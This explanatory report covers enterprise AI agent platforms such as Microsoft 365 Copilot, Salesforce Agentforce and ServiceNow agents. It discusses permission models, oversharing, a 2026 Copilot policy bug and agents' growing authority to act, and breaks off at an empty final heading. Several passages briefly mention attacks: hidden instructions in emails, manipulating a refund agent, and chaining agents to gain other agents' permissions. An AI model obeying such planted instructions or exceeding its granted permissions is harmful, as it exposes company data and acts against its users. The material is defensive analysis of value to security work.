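# Enterprise AI agents with access to company data and business actions

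## What is an enterprise agent platform, and how widely is it used?

An enterprise agent platform is a commercial product that lets an organisation run artificial intelligence (AI) agents on its own data and business systems. Prominent examples are Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow's AI agents. They connect language models to a company's email, documents, customer records and support tickets. Early versions in 2023 mostly searched and summarised this information. By late 2026, vendors were selling agents that also update sales records, send messages and start business processes. Security researchers, many of whom work for firms that sell security products, have found ways to make such agents disclose data or act against their users.

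### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of text one fragment at a time. If the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer. On its own, the model cannot look up a company's expense records or send an email.

An agent gets this access through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. When the model needs a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software reads the request, runs it, and adds the result to the text the model continues from. Suppose an employee, Tom, asks whether finance has approved his expense claim for a trip to Berlin. The model writes a request to search the expense system for Tom's Berlin claims. The software runs the search and returns two records, one approved and one pending. The model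 then answers Tom or, if something is missing, calls another tool.

Changing a record works the same way. If the list includes a tool for submitting claims, the model can fill in the amount and date and submit a claim, which creates a new record in the expense system. A step that changes something, such as sending an email, editing a record or creating an account, is called a write action. The same model can read or write, depending on the tools the software offers it and the permissions behind them.

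Few companies want to program every such link themselves, so vendors sell connectors, ready-made links that let an agent read from or act in another system. Many newer connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 for presenting tools and data to a model. In August 2026, for example, Salesforce (2026) announced a plugin for Anthropic's Claude with 37 prebuilt sales skills. A salesperson working in Claude can use it to look up and update records of current deals in Salesforce.

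An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps with software tools to reach a goal. For example, an agent asked to clear a backlog of expense claims might read each claim, compare it with the travel policy, email employees about missing receipts and approve the rest. An assistant, by contrast, only provides answers, and a person decides what to do with them. Vendors use the word "agent" more loosely. Microsoft's documentation describes agents as custom versions of Copilot that combine instructions, knowledge and skills, a definition that also covers a tool that only answers questions from a folder of documents.

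### The main products

All three vendors run their software as a cloud service shared by many customers. Each customer has a separate account and data area, called a tenant. An administrator is the employee who controls the tenant's rules and settings. A maker is an employee who builds an agent, often without programming.

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside the Office applications and Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. It draws on the email, calendars, chats and files that a company keeps in Microsoft 365, and connectors extend it to other systems, including the project tracker Jira and Microsoft's business software, Dynamics 365. Users can build agents from instructions, data sources and actions in a companion product, Copilot Studio. Administrators can enable, block, assign or remove agents in the Microsoft 365 admin center. These agents may come from Microsoft, outside developers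 or the company's own employees.

Companies pay for Copilot by the seat, with one licence per employee, and some also pay for their agents' usage. Buyers vary widely in size. Microsoft sells a version for small and midsize businesses with up to 300 seats per tenant. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had grown more than eightfold in a year. Thousands of organisations have bought E7, a bundle of Copilot, Microsoft's security products and its software for managing agents.

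Salesforce sells customer relationship management software, which companies use to record their customers, deals and complaints. Its main buyers are sales, marketing and customer service departments. Its Agentforce agents read those records, answer customers' questions and update deals or cases.

The name "Agentforce" has covered different Salesforce products at different times. In October 2025, Salesforce added it to the names of about two dozen products, so Sales Cloud became Agentforce Sales. In September 2026, the company removed it from some of the biggest, according to *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names* (Dina, 2026). Sales Cloud got its old name back, and Agentforce Sales became one capability within it. Salesforce kept selling the agents themselves.

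Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests, such as repairing a laptop, creating an account for a new employee or answering a question about parental leave. Its traditional customers are IT departments, but personnel and customer service departments also use it. Its AI agents read the request and the company's help articles, look up the affected person or device, and can carry out the fix or pass the case to an employee.

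Google offers agents through its Vertex AI cloud service, Anthropic sells Claude Managed Agents, and OpenAI sells business versions of ChatGPT.

Companies often use several of these products together, and the vendors encourage it. In December 2026 Salesforce introduced ChatGPTforce, which links ChatGPT and OpenAI's agents to Salesforce data, after introducing similar links for Copilot and Claude (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). Agents from four companies may therefore be able to reach the same customer record.

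### Whose authority the agent uses

Whenever an agent opens a file or changes a record, the system that holds it checks whether a particular account has permission. There are three common ways to choose that account, and an agent that answers questions about expenses can illustrate all of them. Maria, a finance manager, built the agent. Tom, who works in sales, asks it how much the company spent on travel last month. Maria can open every expense claim in the company, but Tom can open only his own.

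With delegated access, the agent acts with the permissions of the person using it. The expense system treats the agent's search as Tom's, so the agent finds only Tom's own claims and cannot work out the company's total. If Maria asks the same question, she gets the full sum. Microsoft says Copilot works this way with company files, surfacing only organisational data that the user already has permission to view (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). Salesforce made a similar promise for ChatGPTforce. Desiree Motamedi, its chief product marketing officer, told reporters that the permissions and controls companies have already established "carry through". How much either promise protects a company depends on how carefully it set its permissions. Many files and sites are open to more employees than their owners intended, a problem known as oversharing.

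Embedded credentials are login rights, usually the maker's, that are stored in the agent and used for everyone who runs it. Maria stores her own login in the expenses agent when she builds it. Tom now gets the company-wide total, and if the agent can also list individual claims, he can read his colleagues' claims. The expense system's log records his question under Maria's name because the agent uses her account. Maria may have set it up this way because Tom and most of his colleagues have no account in the finance system, so an agent with delegated access would be useless to them. But if she moves to a more senior post and her access grows, so does the access of everyone who uses her agent.

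An agent identity is an agent's own account, with its own permissions and log entries. An administrator could create one for the expenses agent and let it read monthly totals but not individual claims. Tom and Maria would then get the same answer, the log would show the agent's name, and the administrator could shut the account without changing anyone's own access. Microsoft's version is Entra Agent ID, named after Entra, its system for managing accounts and logins. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) extended it to agents from other vendors, including Salesforce, ServiceNow, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When a company connects one of these vendors' platforms, the agents on it receive identities automatically. Microsoft expected to finish the rollout in December.

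Giving an agent its own account does not by itself limit what it can reach. If the administrator lets the expenses agent read every claim, Tom can again use it to learn what is in claims he could not open himself, unless the agent's instructions or another check prevent it. One agent may also combine these arrangements, for example by reading Tom's calendar with Tom's permissions and searching the expense system with Maria's stored login.

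The choice matters more once the agent can change data. Suppose Maria adds a tool that approves claims. With delegated access, the agent cannot approve claims at Tom's request, because Tom has no right to approve them. With Maria's stored login, it could approve Tom's claim at his request, and the log would record Maria as the approver. With an agent identity, the result depends on whether the administrator gave the agent's account the right to approve claims, and the log would at least record any approval as made by an agent.

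### How widely organisations use these products

Almost all the available figures come from the vendors, and they measure different things.

The largest count of agents comes from Agent 365, Microsoft's register and control panel for agents. Microsoft says organisations registered more than 50 million agents there between its launch in May 2026 and 17 November. The figure counts every registered agent, whether or not anyone uses it day to day. It also includes other vendors' agents, because once a company connects a platform such as Agentforce, Agent 365 adds that platform's agents to the register. Microsoft's documentation uses "agent" so broadly that an unknown share of the 50 million probably only answer questions.

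*Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reported that Microsoft had counted nearly 40 million registered agents across tens of thousands of companies by late July. Roughly three-quarters of the total was therefore registered in the first three months, which looks more like companies cataloguing agents they already had than a sudden burst of building. The July figures give an average of between 400 and 2,000 agents per company, which few administrators could review by hand.

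Microsoft also says that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest in the United States by revenue, use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools, which are meant for people who write little or no code. John repeated the figure in December 2026, but it dates from a Microsoft post in February. A company with one active agent presumably counts the same as one with thousands. The figure shows that non-programmers were building agents at most large American companies by early 2026, but it doesn't measure how much work those agents did.

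Microsoft's latest count for Copilot, from July 2026, is more than 30 million paid seats. A paid seat is a licence, which an employee may use all day or never. Microsoft 365 had 470 million paid seats in October, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). If the July Copilot number still roughly held, about one Microsoft 365 seat in sixteen had a Copilot licence, though the number had probably risen. Microsoft said in October that daily Copilot users were up nearly 50% on the previous quarter and more than fivefold on the previous year. It gave no new user numbers, so people outside the company can't work out how many daily users there are.

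Salesforce measures use in Agentic Work Units, its name for tasks that its AI completes. The company reported 7.2 billion of them for its third fiscal quarter, which ended on 31 October 2026 (Xinhua, *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income*, 2026). The total includes tasks completed by AI features as well as agents (EconoTimes, *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3*, 2026). It does not separate tasks that changed a record from those that only read one.

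Salesforce compared the 7.2 billion tasks with a restated figure of 4 billion. EconoTimes says only that the 4 billion is from "an earlier period", but Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, identifies the period as the previous quarter, May to July. In August, Salesforce (2026) had reported 3.2 billion tasks for those months. The restatement raised that count by 25%, perhaps because the company now includes more kinds of activity. On the restated basis, use grew by 80% from one quarter to the next. Comparing the new total with the original 3.2 billion gives 125%, but part of that increase comes from the restatement.

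Revenue would be a useful check on these usage counts, since it shows what customers will pay for. In August, Salesforce put Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, at more than $1.5 billion, up over 240% in a year. From that quarter on, the figure also included the company's other AI offerings, the Slackbot assistant in its chat program Slack, and Headless 360, a set of tools for building applications and agents. Salesforce then stopped reporting Agentforce revenue in its results of 2 December 2026. It had published the number in each of the previous four quarters and gave no detailed public reason for the change, Faisal reports. One possible explanation is that Salesforce increasingly bundles agents into licences that customers already buy, which makes the agents' share of the price hard to separate. The company's broader accounts don't isolate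 revenue from agents either. For fiscal 2027, Salesforce (2026) divided its revenue into two main categories, "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other", and the first covers whole applications with agents inside them.

There is less evidence from customers, and it is less positive. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* described a report on Salesforce customers who were still working out how to benefit from agents and doubted that their data was ready for agents.

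## What does "only what the user can already see" guarantee?

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses delegated access when it answers questions from company data, so it should return only files and messages that the employee who asked could already open. Copilot cannot determine whether the employee was supposed to have that access.

### How Copilot answers a question

When someone asks a question, Copilot searches an index that Microsoft prepared in advance instead of reading through the company's files. Part of the index matches keywords, like an ordinary search engine. Another part, the semantic index, stores pieces of text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search can find a relevant document that shares no words with the question.

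Microsoft describes two levels of semantic index. The tenant-level index covers Word documents, PDFs and other text files on SharePoint, the part of Microsoft 365 where companies keep shared files and internal websites. It also covers data that connectors bring in from other systems. The user-level index covers an employee's mailbox and the documents they have written, shared or commented on. Microsoft turns indexing on automatically. Administrators can't turn it off, though they can exclude individual SharePoint sites.

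Suppose Tom, the salesperson from the expenses example, wants to find an email in which a colleague praised a supplier's design work. He types his question into Copilot in Word, and the following happens:

1. Copilot searches the index and Microsoft Graph, the service through which Microsoft's programs reach a tenant's emails, files, chats and calendars. Because the search works on meaning, it can find an email that says "amazed" but never "praise".
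2. The search leaves out anything that Tom has no permission to view.
3. Copilot adds text from the remaining results to Tom's question. Microsoft calls this grounding.
4. A language model receives the question with the added text and writes a response.
5. Copilot consults Microsoft Graph and the index again to process the response, then shows Tom the answer.

The permission check happens before any file text reaches the language model, so the model never receives the text of a file that Tom can't view. Tom therefore can't get that text out of the model with a clever question. This is much safer than giving the model every file and instructing it to keep some of them secret.

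### What the permission check can and cannot do

Microsoft promises that Copilot does not access data the signed-in user has no permission to access. For most files, permission to view is enough. Some companies also attach sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to files and emails, and these labels can trigger encryption. Microsoft says that if a label encrypts a file, the user also needs a right called EXTRACT before Copilot can summarise it. Tom may therefore be able to read an encrypted contract but not get a summary of it from Copilot.

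The check applies the permission settings even when they are wrong. If Tom moved from the personnel department to sales and nobody removed his old access, the personnel files still pass the check. Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot can show people data they still have access to from a previous department. These may include files Tom has forgotten or never knew about. In its 2024 guidance for SharePoint administrators, Microsoft warned that Copilot uses everything a user has access to, including widely shared files the user is unaware of.

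The check also depends on current information. Knostic, a security company, found a delay between a user losing access to a file and Copilot registering the change. During that delay, the user could still question Copilot about the file, even though they could no longer open it. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

The check also does not depend on who wrote the content. An email from a stranger passes because Tom is allowed to read his own mail, even if the email contains hidden instructions meant for Copilot.

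### How files become open to too many people

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks organisations encounter when they deploy Copilot. Some of it comes from carelessness, as when employees upload a file without checking who can open the folder, or share it with a large group instead of only the colleagues who need it. SharePoint makes this easy because its sharing settings default to the most permissive option, according to Microsoft's current guidance for administrators.

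A Microsoft employee posting as alexpozin (2024), in *From Oversharing to Optimization*, listed five common causes:

- sites whose privacy settings let in the whole organisation
- default sharing options set to "everyone"
- files or folders whose permissions no longer match those of the site they are in
- sharing with "everyone except external users", a built-in group that contains all employees
- files and sites without sensitivity labels

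Mismatched permissions are easy to overlook. A folder normally takes its permissions from its site, but an employee can give it separate ones. If the site's owner later restricts the site, that folder may stay open.

Links that work for everyone in the company are a partial exception. According to Microsoft, a file shared this way is indexed only for users who have opened the link, so it does not appear in every employee's Copilot results. A salary list behind a company-wide link that three people have opened is therefore harder to find through Copilot than the same list on a site open to all staff.

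Estimates of how common oversharing is come from companies that sell tools to combat it. *It only sees your slice* cites an April 2026 report by Concentric AI, a data security vendor, which found that 16% of business-critical data was overshared, or about 802,000 files per organisation. In Techstrong TV's *Agentic AI is Forcing a Reckoning in Enterprise Permissions* (2026), Oso's chief executive discussed another vendor study, by Oso and Cyera, which found that employees never use 96% of their permissions. Some unused permissions are reasonable, such as access to a fire safety plan that most employees are allowed to open but few ever do. Still, with so many permissions unused, companies could probably remove a lot of access without anyone noticing.

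Even a low rate of permission errors can expose many files. A company with 5,000 employees, all of whom have Copilot, might have one million files, with 1% of them on sites open to everyone by mistake. Each employee could then reach those 10,000 files through Copilot, which makes up to 50 million unintended pairs of employee and file.

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 exposed files contain salaries. An employee who opened the files at random would go through about 200 before finding one. At a minute per file, that would take more than three hours, and the employee would have no reason to start. With Copilot, it might take one question about pay. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would leave 1,000 exposed files, five of them with salaries if the proportion stayed the same, and Copilot would still need to find only one.

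### Did the effort of searching protect companies?

Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, a startup that sells monitoring for corporate agents, argues that it did. Companies designed their permission systems for humans, he told John, and assumed that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". Agents "don't get frustrated or tired", so this protection disappears. He adds that agents find and exploit excessive permissions the same way they find vulnerabilities in software.

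Oso's *Least Privilege Manifesto* similarly argues that companies could tolerate giving employees broad access because people work slowly and keep business hours. Oso sells software for managing permissions, so, like Zenity, it profits if companies believe this.

Tony Redmond describes the same situation and has less to gain from the argument, since he writes for a handbook for Microsoft 365 administrators and does not sell security software. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Redmond (2026) wrote that when Microsoft announced Copilot, permissions in many companies were "an unmanaged jungle" and security "happened through obscurity".

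The usual reply is that the permissions are at fault and the problem is older than AI. "Copilot didn't create the oversharing problem. It just gave it a prompt interface," according to Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*. Before the company bought Copilot, any employee could have read a salary list on an open site, and so could a thief with any employee's password.

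The reply is right about the cause, because correcting the imaginary company's 10,000 permissions would remove the files from everyone's Copilot, while cancelling Copilot would leave them open. Searching was also never as hard as Bargury's argument implies. SharePoint had a search box long before Copilot, and an employee who typed "salaries" into it could have found a badly protected file called "Salaries 2022".

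But Copilot does more than that search box. It can find the file even if it's titled "Comp review final", and it can summarise twenty documents that an employee would otherwise have to open one by one. It can also show a sensitive file to someone who wasn't looking for it. Few employees used to search for layoff plans, but many ask an assistant about their team's priorities for next year, and a layoff plan is relevant to that question.

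Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery supports Bargury on this point. It hides a SharePoint site from Copilot and company-wide search without changing the site's permissions. Microsoft recommends it for content that must stay accessible but shouldn't be easy to discover. Hiding a site this way protects its content only if ease of discovery matters as well as permissions.

Bargury's comparison with finding software vulnerabilities fits some products better than others. An agent that runs hundreds of searches to complete a task may well come across every badly protected folder, while Copilot will probably use only a few documents to answer a single question.

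Both sides can be right, because one explains where the exposure came from and the other explains what made it more dangerous. A company whose open sites never leaked data before Copilot can't conclude that those sites are safe now.

There is little public evidence of actual leaks, and the best-known example is fictional. On 1 December 2026, Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of the technology advisory firm The Confluencial, posted a comic sketch on TikTok in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job ending in February. Cheatham's character also claims that Copilot can reach every file on the company's SharePoint site. That is an exaggeration, because a real employee would see the file only if she already had permission to view it.

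Bargury told John that Zenity had often seen agents disclose important information to employees who were not entitled to it, but he didn't name any companies or give a number. He was speaking of agents in general, so some of the cases may involve agents that run on a maker's stored login instead of delegated access. His account makes it likely that such leaks happen but doesn't show how often. If a layoff plan leaks this way, neither the company nor the employees who read it have much reason to publicise it.

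### Microsoft's clean-up guidance

Redmond calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering". Microsoft's guidance from March 2024, a year after it announced the product, shows some of what was missing. Microsoft told administrators to look for files shared with "everyone except external users", but the report listing these files was still in private preview and required sign-up. A feature for asking site owners to review access to their sites was due that spring. Several of the recommended tools required an additional licence, SharePoint Advanced Management.

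Microsoft offered Restricted SharePoint Search as a temporary way around the problem. It limits Copilot and company-wide search to sites that the company selects, which gives administrators time to correct permissions on the other sites. But Copilot also can't use those sites to answer legitimate questions.

In December 2024 Microsoft published a three-phase plan for dealing with oversharing. In an optional pilot, a small group of employees uses Copilot with low-risk content. The company then extends Copilot to everyone while it looks for overshared sites and protects sensitive data. After that, it keeps monitoring and automates what it can. For customers on E3, one of Microsoft's standard business licences, Microsoft suggests a two-to-four-day pilot that starts with a list of the 100 most visited sites. This is a reasonable way to choose content for a trial, but it reveals little about forgotten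 sites. Those sites were protected most by being hard to find, and Copilot can search them once the company lifts the pilot's limits.

The tools have improved since then. By July 2025 Microsoft had included SharePoint Advanced Management in Copilot licences, although Satterfield (2025) warned in *How SharePoint Advanced Management Impacts Copilot Governance* that companies might find the product's controls too coarse. Redmond describes the technical landscape in 2026 as "very different" from the one at launch.

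Microsoft now advises administrators to check every 30 days for overshared content and for sites that are inactive or have no owner. One report lists the 100 sites where employees shared the most content with the entire organisation in the past 28 days. It would not include a folder that someone opened to all staff in 2016, so administrators also need a report on current permissions. Microsoft considers a site high-risk if it has several problems at once, for example if it holds sensitive data and has links that work for anyone who receives them.

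For sites that need immediate protection, administrators can use restricted access control, which blocks everyone outside a chosen group, including people with older permissions or links. This fixes the overly broad access, whereas Restricted Content Discovery only makes the files harder to find.

No single clean-up lasts. As Petri points out, permissions start to drift again as soon as employees create new teams, folders and links.

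### The confidential-email error of February 2026

Companies may also want to keep Copilot from using material that its users are allowed to read. For example, an employee could paste a summary of a confidential email into a new document that has no label. Microsoft therefore lets administrators set data loss prevention (DLP) policies, which restrict how software handles sensitive information. A DLP policy can make Copilot ignore every email and document labeled "Confidential".

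In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels and a policy that should have excluded them. Other folders, including inboxes, do not appear to have been affected. However, sent replies often contain earlier messages, so Copilot presumably also processed other people's text, as TechRadar noted in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

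Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February that blamed "a code issue", and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). On 20 February, 30 days after the first reports, the fix had reached most but not all affected environments, TechInformed reported. Microsoft did not disclose when the error began, so it may have lasted much longer.

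Microsoft also did not disclose how many companies or emails the error affected. Copilot had about 15 million paid seats at the time, but the error could affect only companies that had set up such a policy. Microsoft classified the incident as an advisory, which usually means limited scope or impact, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*.

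Redmond's own tenant was affected, though he learned of the problem only from a reader's comment. He then sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. The fix had arrived by then, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, which is how the policy should work.

In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This fits the known facts, since the emails were in the users' own folders. The spokesperson also said that data protection policies had "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot had not behaved as intended. The policies were in place, but Copilot did not follow them in those two folders, so a customer who had set one up to keep Copilot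 out of confidential email did not get that protection.

Redmond conceded that drafts matter less, because the user hasn't shared them with anyone. He was more critical about Sent Items, because confidential messages routinely end up there and Microsoft could easily have tested for the fault before release. He asked Microsoft to publish a full report and explain whether the fault had existed from the beginning or was introduced by a later change.

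## How did reading turn into acting between 2023 and 2026?

In March 2023 Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot as a tool that answers questions and writes drafts. By November 2026 the company was giving some customers early access to Autopilot, an agent that can follow up on emails and manage a project without waiting for a prompt. Salesforce and ServiceNow also gave their agents more authority in these years. Some of the new abilities were added without requiring a new decision from the customer.

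### Six levels of authority

Tom's expense claim for Berlin can illustrate how much an agent may do and what can go wrong:

1. Search and summarise: the agent tells Tom which receipts are missing. It may also show him something he should not see.
2. Draft for a person to send: the agent writes an email asking the hotel for a receipt, and Tom sends it. If he doesn't read it carefully, its errors go out under his name.
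3. Act after a person confirms: the agent shows Tom the email and sends it when he clicks a button. One careless click is now enough to send a message or delete a file.
4. Act when an event triggers it: the receipt arrives at night, and the agent submits the claim. Nobody may be there to notice a mistake, and anyone who can email Tom can set the agent in motion.
5. Call other agents: Tom's agent passes the claim to the finance department's agent, which approves it. An error can spread from one agent to the next, and Tom's agent can bring about something that its own permissions don't allow.
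6. Administer the system: the agent changes who may approve claims, or which agents the company allows. A single wrong change can affect every employee.

An agent that administers a system doesn't necessarily act freely. Microsoft's agent for administrators needs a person to confirm every change.

| Product | Date | Level of authority | What the customer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Announced 16 March 2023, on general sale 1 November 2023 | Searches, summarises and drafts | Buy licences |
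| Copilot Studio | Announced 15 November 2023 | Ranges from answering to acting, depending on the maker | Build each agent |
| Agentforce | Announced September 2024, on general sale October 2024 | Acts when a customer's message or another event triggers it | Buy it and set up each agent |
| Microsoft's autonomous agents | Announced 21 October 2024 | Act when an event triggers them | Add a trigger to an agent |
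| ServiceNow's AI agents | Announced September 2024, with a tool for coordinating them in January 2025 | Act after confirmation or on their own, and call other agents | Choose how much supervision each agent needs |
| Copilot Cowork | Announced 9 March 2026, on general sale 16 June 2026 | Acts after confirmation, and can start tasks on a schedule | Switch it on and pay by use |
| Microsoft 365 Admin agent | On general release 22 July 2026 | Administers the tenant after confirmation | Nothing |
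| Autopilot | Announced 25 September 2026, early access from 17 November 2026 | Acts when an event triggers it, and calls other agents | Set up usage billing and grant access |

### 2023: answers and drafts

When Microsoft (2023) announced Copilot, it told users, "You decide what to keep, modify or discard." Given the sample request "Tell my team how we updated the product strategy", Copilot wrote a status update from the morning's meetings, emails and chats and left the user to decide what to do with it, even though the request sounds like an instruction to send a message.

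The announcement acknowledged that Copilot would sometimes be "usefully wrong". A draft with an error may still be a better starting point than a blank page, but the same error isn't useful in an email that a customer has already received.

Copilot could make some changes from the beginning, such as animating a PowerPoint slide on request, but the user had the slide open and could undo the change. Microsoft also said in its announcement that Copilot would take on "more sophisticated tasks" as it learned about new fields, so customers who bought licences in 2023 had some warning that the product would do more. But the announcement did not list future actions for them to accept or refuse.

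With Copilot Studio, a customer's employees helped decide how much authority an agent had. An employee could build an agent that only answered questions about parental leave, or one that could also submit leave requests through the personnel system. What the agent could do depended on which tools its builder added and whose permissions those tools used, which were sometimes the builder's own.

### 2024: refunds and other actions without an employee present

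Salesforce made Agentforce generally available in October 2024. Many Agentforce agents talk to a company's customers, so often no employee is in the conversation to approve the agent's actions.

Suppose an online shop wants its agent to refund customers for broken goods. An employee first defines the refund as an action, using Salesforce's ordinary automation tools. Like any tool, the action has a description and inputs, here the order number and the amount. The employee also sets conditions, such as an order less than 30 days old and a refund of no more than €100.

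A customer then writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The model compares her message with the descriptions of the available actions and selects the refund. It asks for the order number if she hasn't given it and takes the price from the order. Once the model has both, ordinary software checks the conditions and issues the refund.

The €100 limit is much safer in that software than in the model's instructions. A persuasive customer might convince the model that she deserves €400, but the software would still reject the request. The limit doesn't help if she lies about the lid, because the software can't inspect the kettle.

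The customer has no account that can issue refunds in the shop's systems, so the agent uses its own account. If the shop gave that account access to every customer's orders, the agent might refund the wrong person, either by mistake or because someone manipulated it.

The shop can send refunds above €100 to an employee for approval. It can also have the agent ask the customer to confirm, which catches a wrong order number but not fraud, since a dishonest customer will confirm the refund. The order's history should show the refund and the account that issued it. To find out why the agent issued the refund, the shop also needs a record of the conversation.

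Microsoft announced its autonomous agents on 21 October 2024. People building agents in Copilot Studio could have them start in response to an event, such as a new email or record, instead of waiting for a question. Companies already using Copilot Studio did not need to buy a separate product. The change also meant that a stranger's email could now start an agent as well as supply the text it read.

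### ServiceNow's supervised and autonomous settings

ServiceNow announced its AI agents in September 2024. Companies can run them in supervised mode, where the agent proposes a step and waits for a person to approve it, or in autonomous mode, where it carries out the step and continues.

For example, an employee might report on a Sunday evening that she is locked out of her account. A supervised agent can identify the account and propose unlocking it, but she has to wait until someone approves. An autonomous agent can unlock it within a minute. If a thief who had stolen her phone made the request, the autonomous agent would unlock the account just as quickly, unless another check stopped it.

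A company could reasonably let agents look up devices and close duplicate tickets autonomously, but require approval for creating accounts or changing permissions. Requiring approval does not change what the agent's account is allowed to do, though. An autonomous agent that can only read help articles is less dangerous than a supervised agent that can create administrator accounts and whose reviewer approves 200 proposals a day.

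In January 2025 ServiceNow announced its AI Agent Orchestrator, which coordinates several agents on one task. One agent might diagnose a network fault and pass it to another that has permission to change the network's settings. Companies therefore don't have to give every agent every permission. But a company can no longer tell what an agent can do from its own permissions alone, because it may be able to use those of other agents. Security researchers later exploited this weakness in ServiceNow.

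### 2026: Copilot starts to act

Copilot began acting later and in smaller steps, two of which Microsoft lists for April 2026. "Agent mode" in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which makes a series of changes directly in a document, became generally available. A version for Outlook that sorts the inbox and manages calendar conflicts became available in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. In the same month, Microsoft was promoting SharePoint backups as protection against "agent-triggered content loss". This risk came with the new abilities, since Copilot could not delete files when it only answered questions.

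Copilot Cowork goes further because it works across several programs. A user describes the result they want, and Cowork makes a plan and carries it out in the background, sometimes over many steps. Microsoft's announcement of 9 March 2026, *Copilot Cowork*, includes an example in which Cowork reviews a user's calendar, asks about priorities and proposes changes. Once the user approves, it accepts, declines or reschedules the meetings. Microsoft built Cowork with technology from Anthropic's similar product, Claude Cowork.

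Customers had to agree to Cowork separately. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, a tenant had to join Frontier, allow agents and accept Anthropic as a subprocessor (an outside company that handles customers' data for Microsoft) to use the preview. Tenants in the European Union had to enable it explicitly because of rules about where their data may go.

When Cowork went on general sale on 16 June, it was off by default, and administrators decided who could use it. Companies paid for usage on top of the Copilot licence. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) said that the audit log already covered Cowork, but listed data loss prevention as "coming soon". Companies could therefore let Cowork send email before they could apply data loss prevention policies to it, the kind of policy that Copilot had failed to follow in February.

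### How Cowork sends an email

Suppose Maria, the finance manager, asks Cowork to remind a supplier about a missing invoice.

1. Cowork searches her email and files for the supplier's address and the details of the order, within her permissions.
2. The model selects the tool for sending email and fills in the recipient, subject and text.
3. Cowork pauses and shows Maria the complete message. For actions of medium or high risk, the dialog also shows a risk level.
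4. Maria can send the email, cancel it, or send it and skip the approval for similar actions in the same conversation.
5. If she approves, Cowork sends the email on her behalf. The request, Cowork's response and any files it created remain available to the company's compliance tools, and the action can be audited.

The preview in step 3 is a strong protection if Maria reads it. She can see if Cowork has chosen the wrong supplier or mentioned a price she wanted to keep confidential. Responsibility also passes to her at this step. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* tells users, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf."

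Microsoft's descriptions of this protection differ. In its list of Copilot resources, Microsoft promises "human approval at each step". The more detailed *Explore how Cowork works* says that actions such as sending an email "typically" pause for approval, and *Copilot Cowork common questions* describes the option "Don't ask again". If Maria has 30 suppliers to remind and chooses that option after the first email, Cowork could send the other 29 without showing them to her. If one of those emails confused two suppliers' orders, the supplier would probably notice before she did.

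Maria would have a good reason to choose it. In its announcement, Microsoft said users could easily run a dozen Cowork tasks at once. If each task needs five approvals and Maria spends 30 seconds on each approval, she will spend half an hour reading dialogs. The more carefully she checks, the less time Cowork saves her. Supervised agents from any vendor have this problem, and it gets worse as the agents become more capable and take on longer tasks.

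Cowork can also run scheduled prompts, which Microsoft's *Application card* defines as recurring tasks that start automatically at a set time. Maria could have it look for missing invoices every Friday without starting the search herself, although sending a reminder could still require her approval.

### An agent for administrators

The Microsoft 365 Admin agent lets administrators manage a tenant, including its users, licences and groups, by typing requests in ordinary language. Topedia's *The Microsoft 365 Admin Agent is now a Microsoft-managed agent* adds that the agent can change Copilot's settings, deploy or block other agents, and manage which outside AI companies may process the tenant's data.

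The agent uses delegated access, so it gives nobody new rights. Every change needs explicit confirmation, and the service where the change happens records it in its audit log. Microsoft says the agent never changes a tenant automatically, but Topedia isn't certain of that.

Mistakes could still be serious. An administrator might ask the agent to remove licences from inactive users, and the agent might treat everyone who hasn't logged in for 60 days as inactive. If the administrator confirms a list of 400 names without checking it, employees on parental leave could lose their licences along with people who have left the company. Someone removing the licences by hand would have had more chances to notice the mistake.

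On 22 July, Microsoft (2026) told customers that this agent was already available worldwide and that Microsoft would pre-install it for everyone with a built-in administrator role. Customers didn't need to take any action, but they could block the agent or restrict who received it. Microsoft asked for a decision before it enabled Cowork, which costs extra, but not before it installed this free agent, which can manage the whole tenant. Microsoft may have considered the administrators' existing permissions and the confirmation step sufficient.

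### Autopilot and the November 2026 announcements

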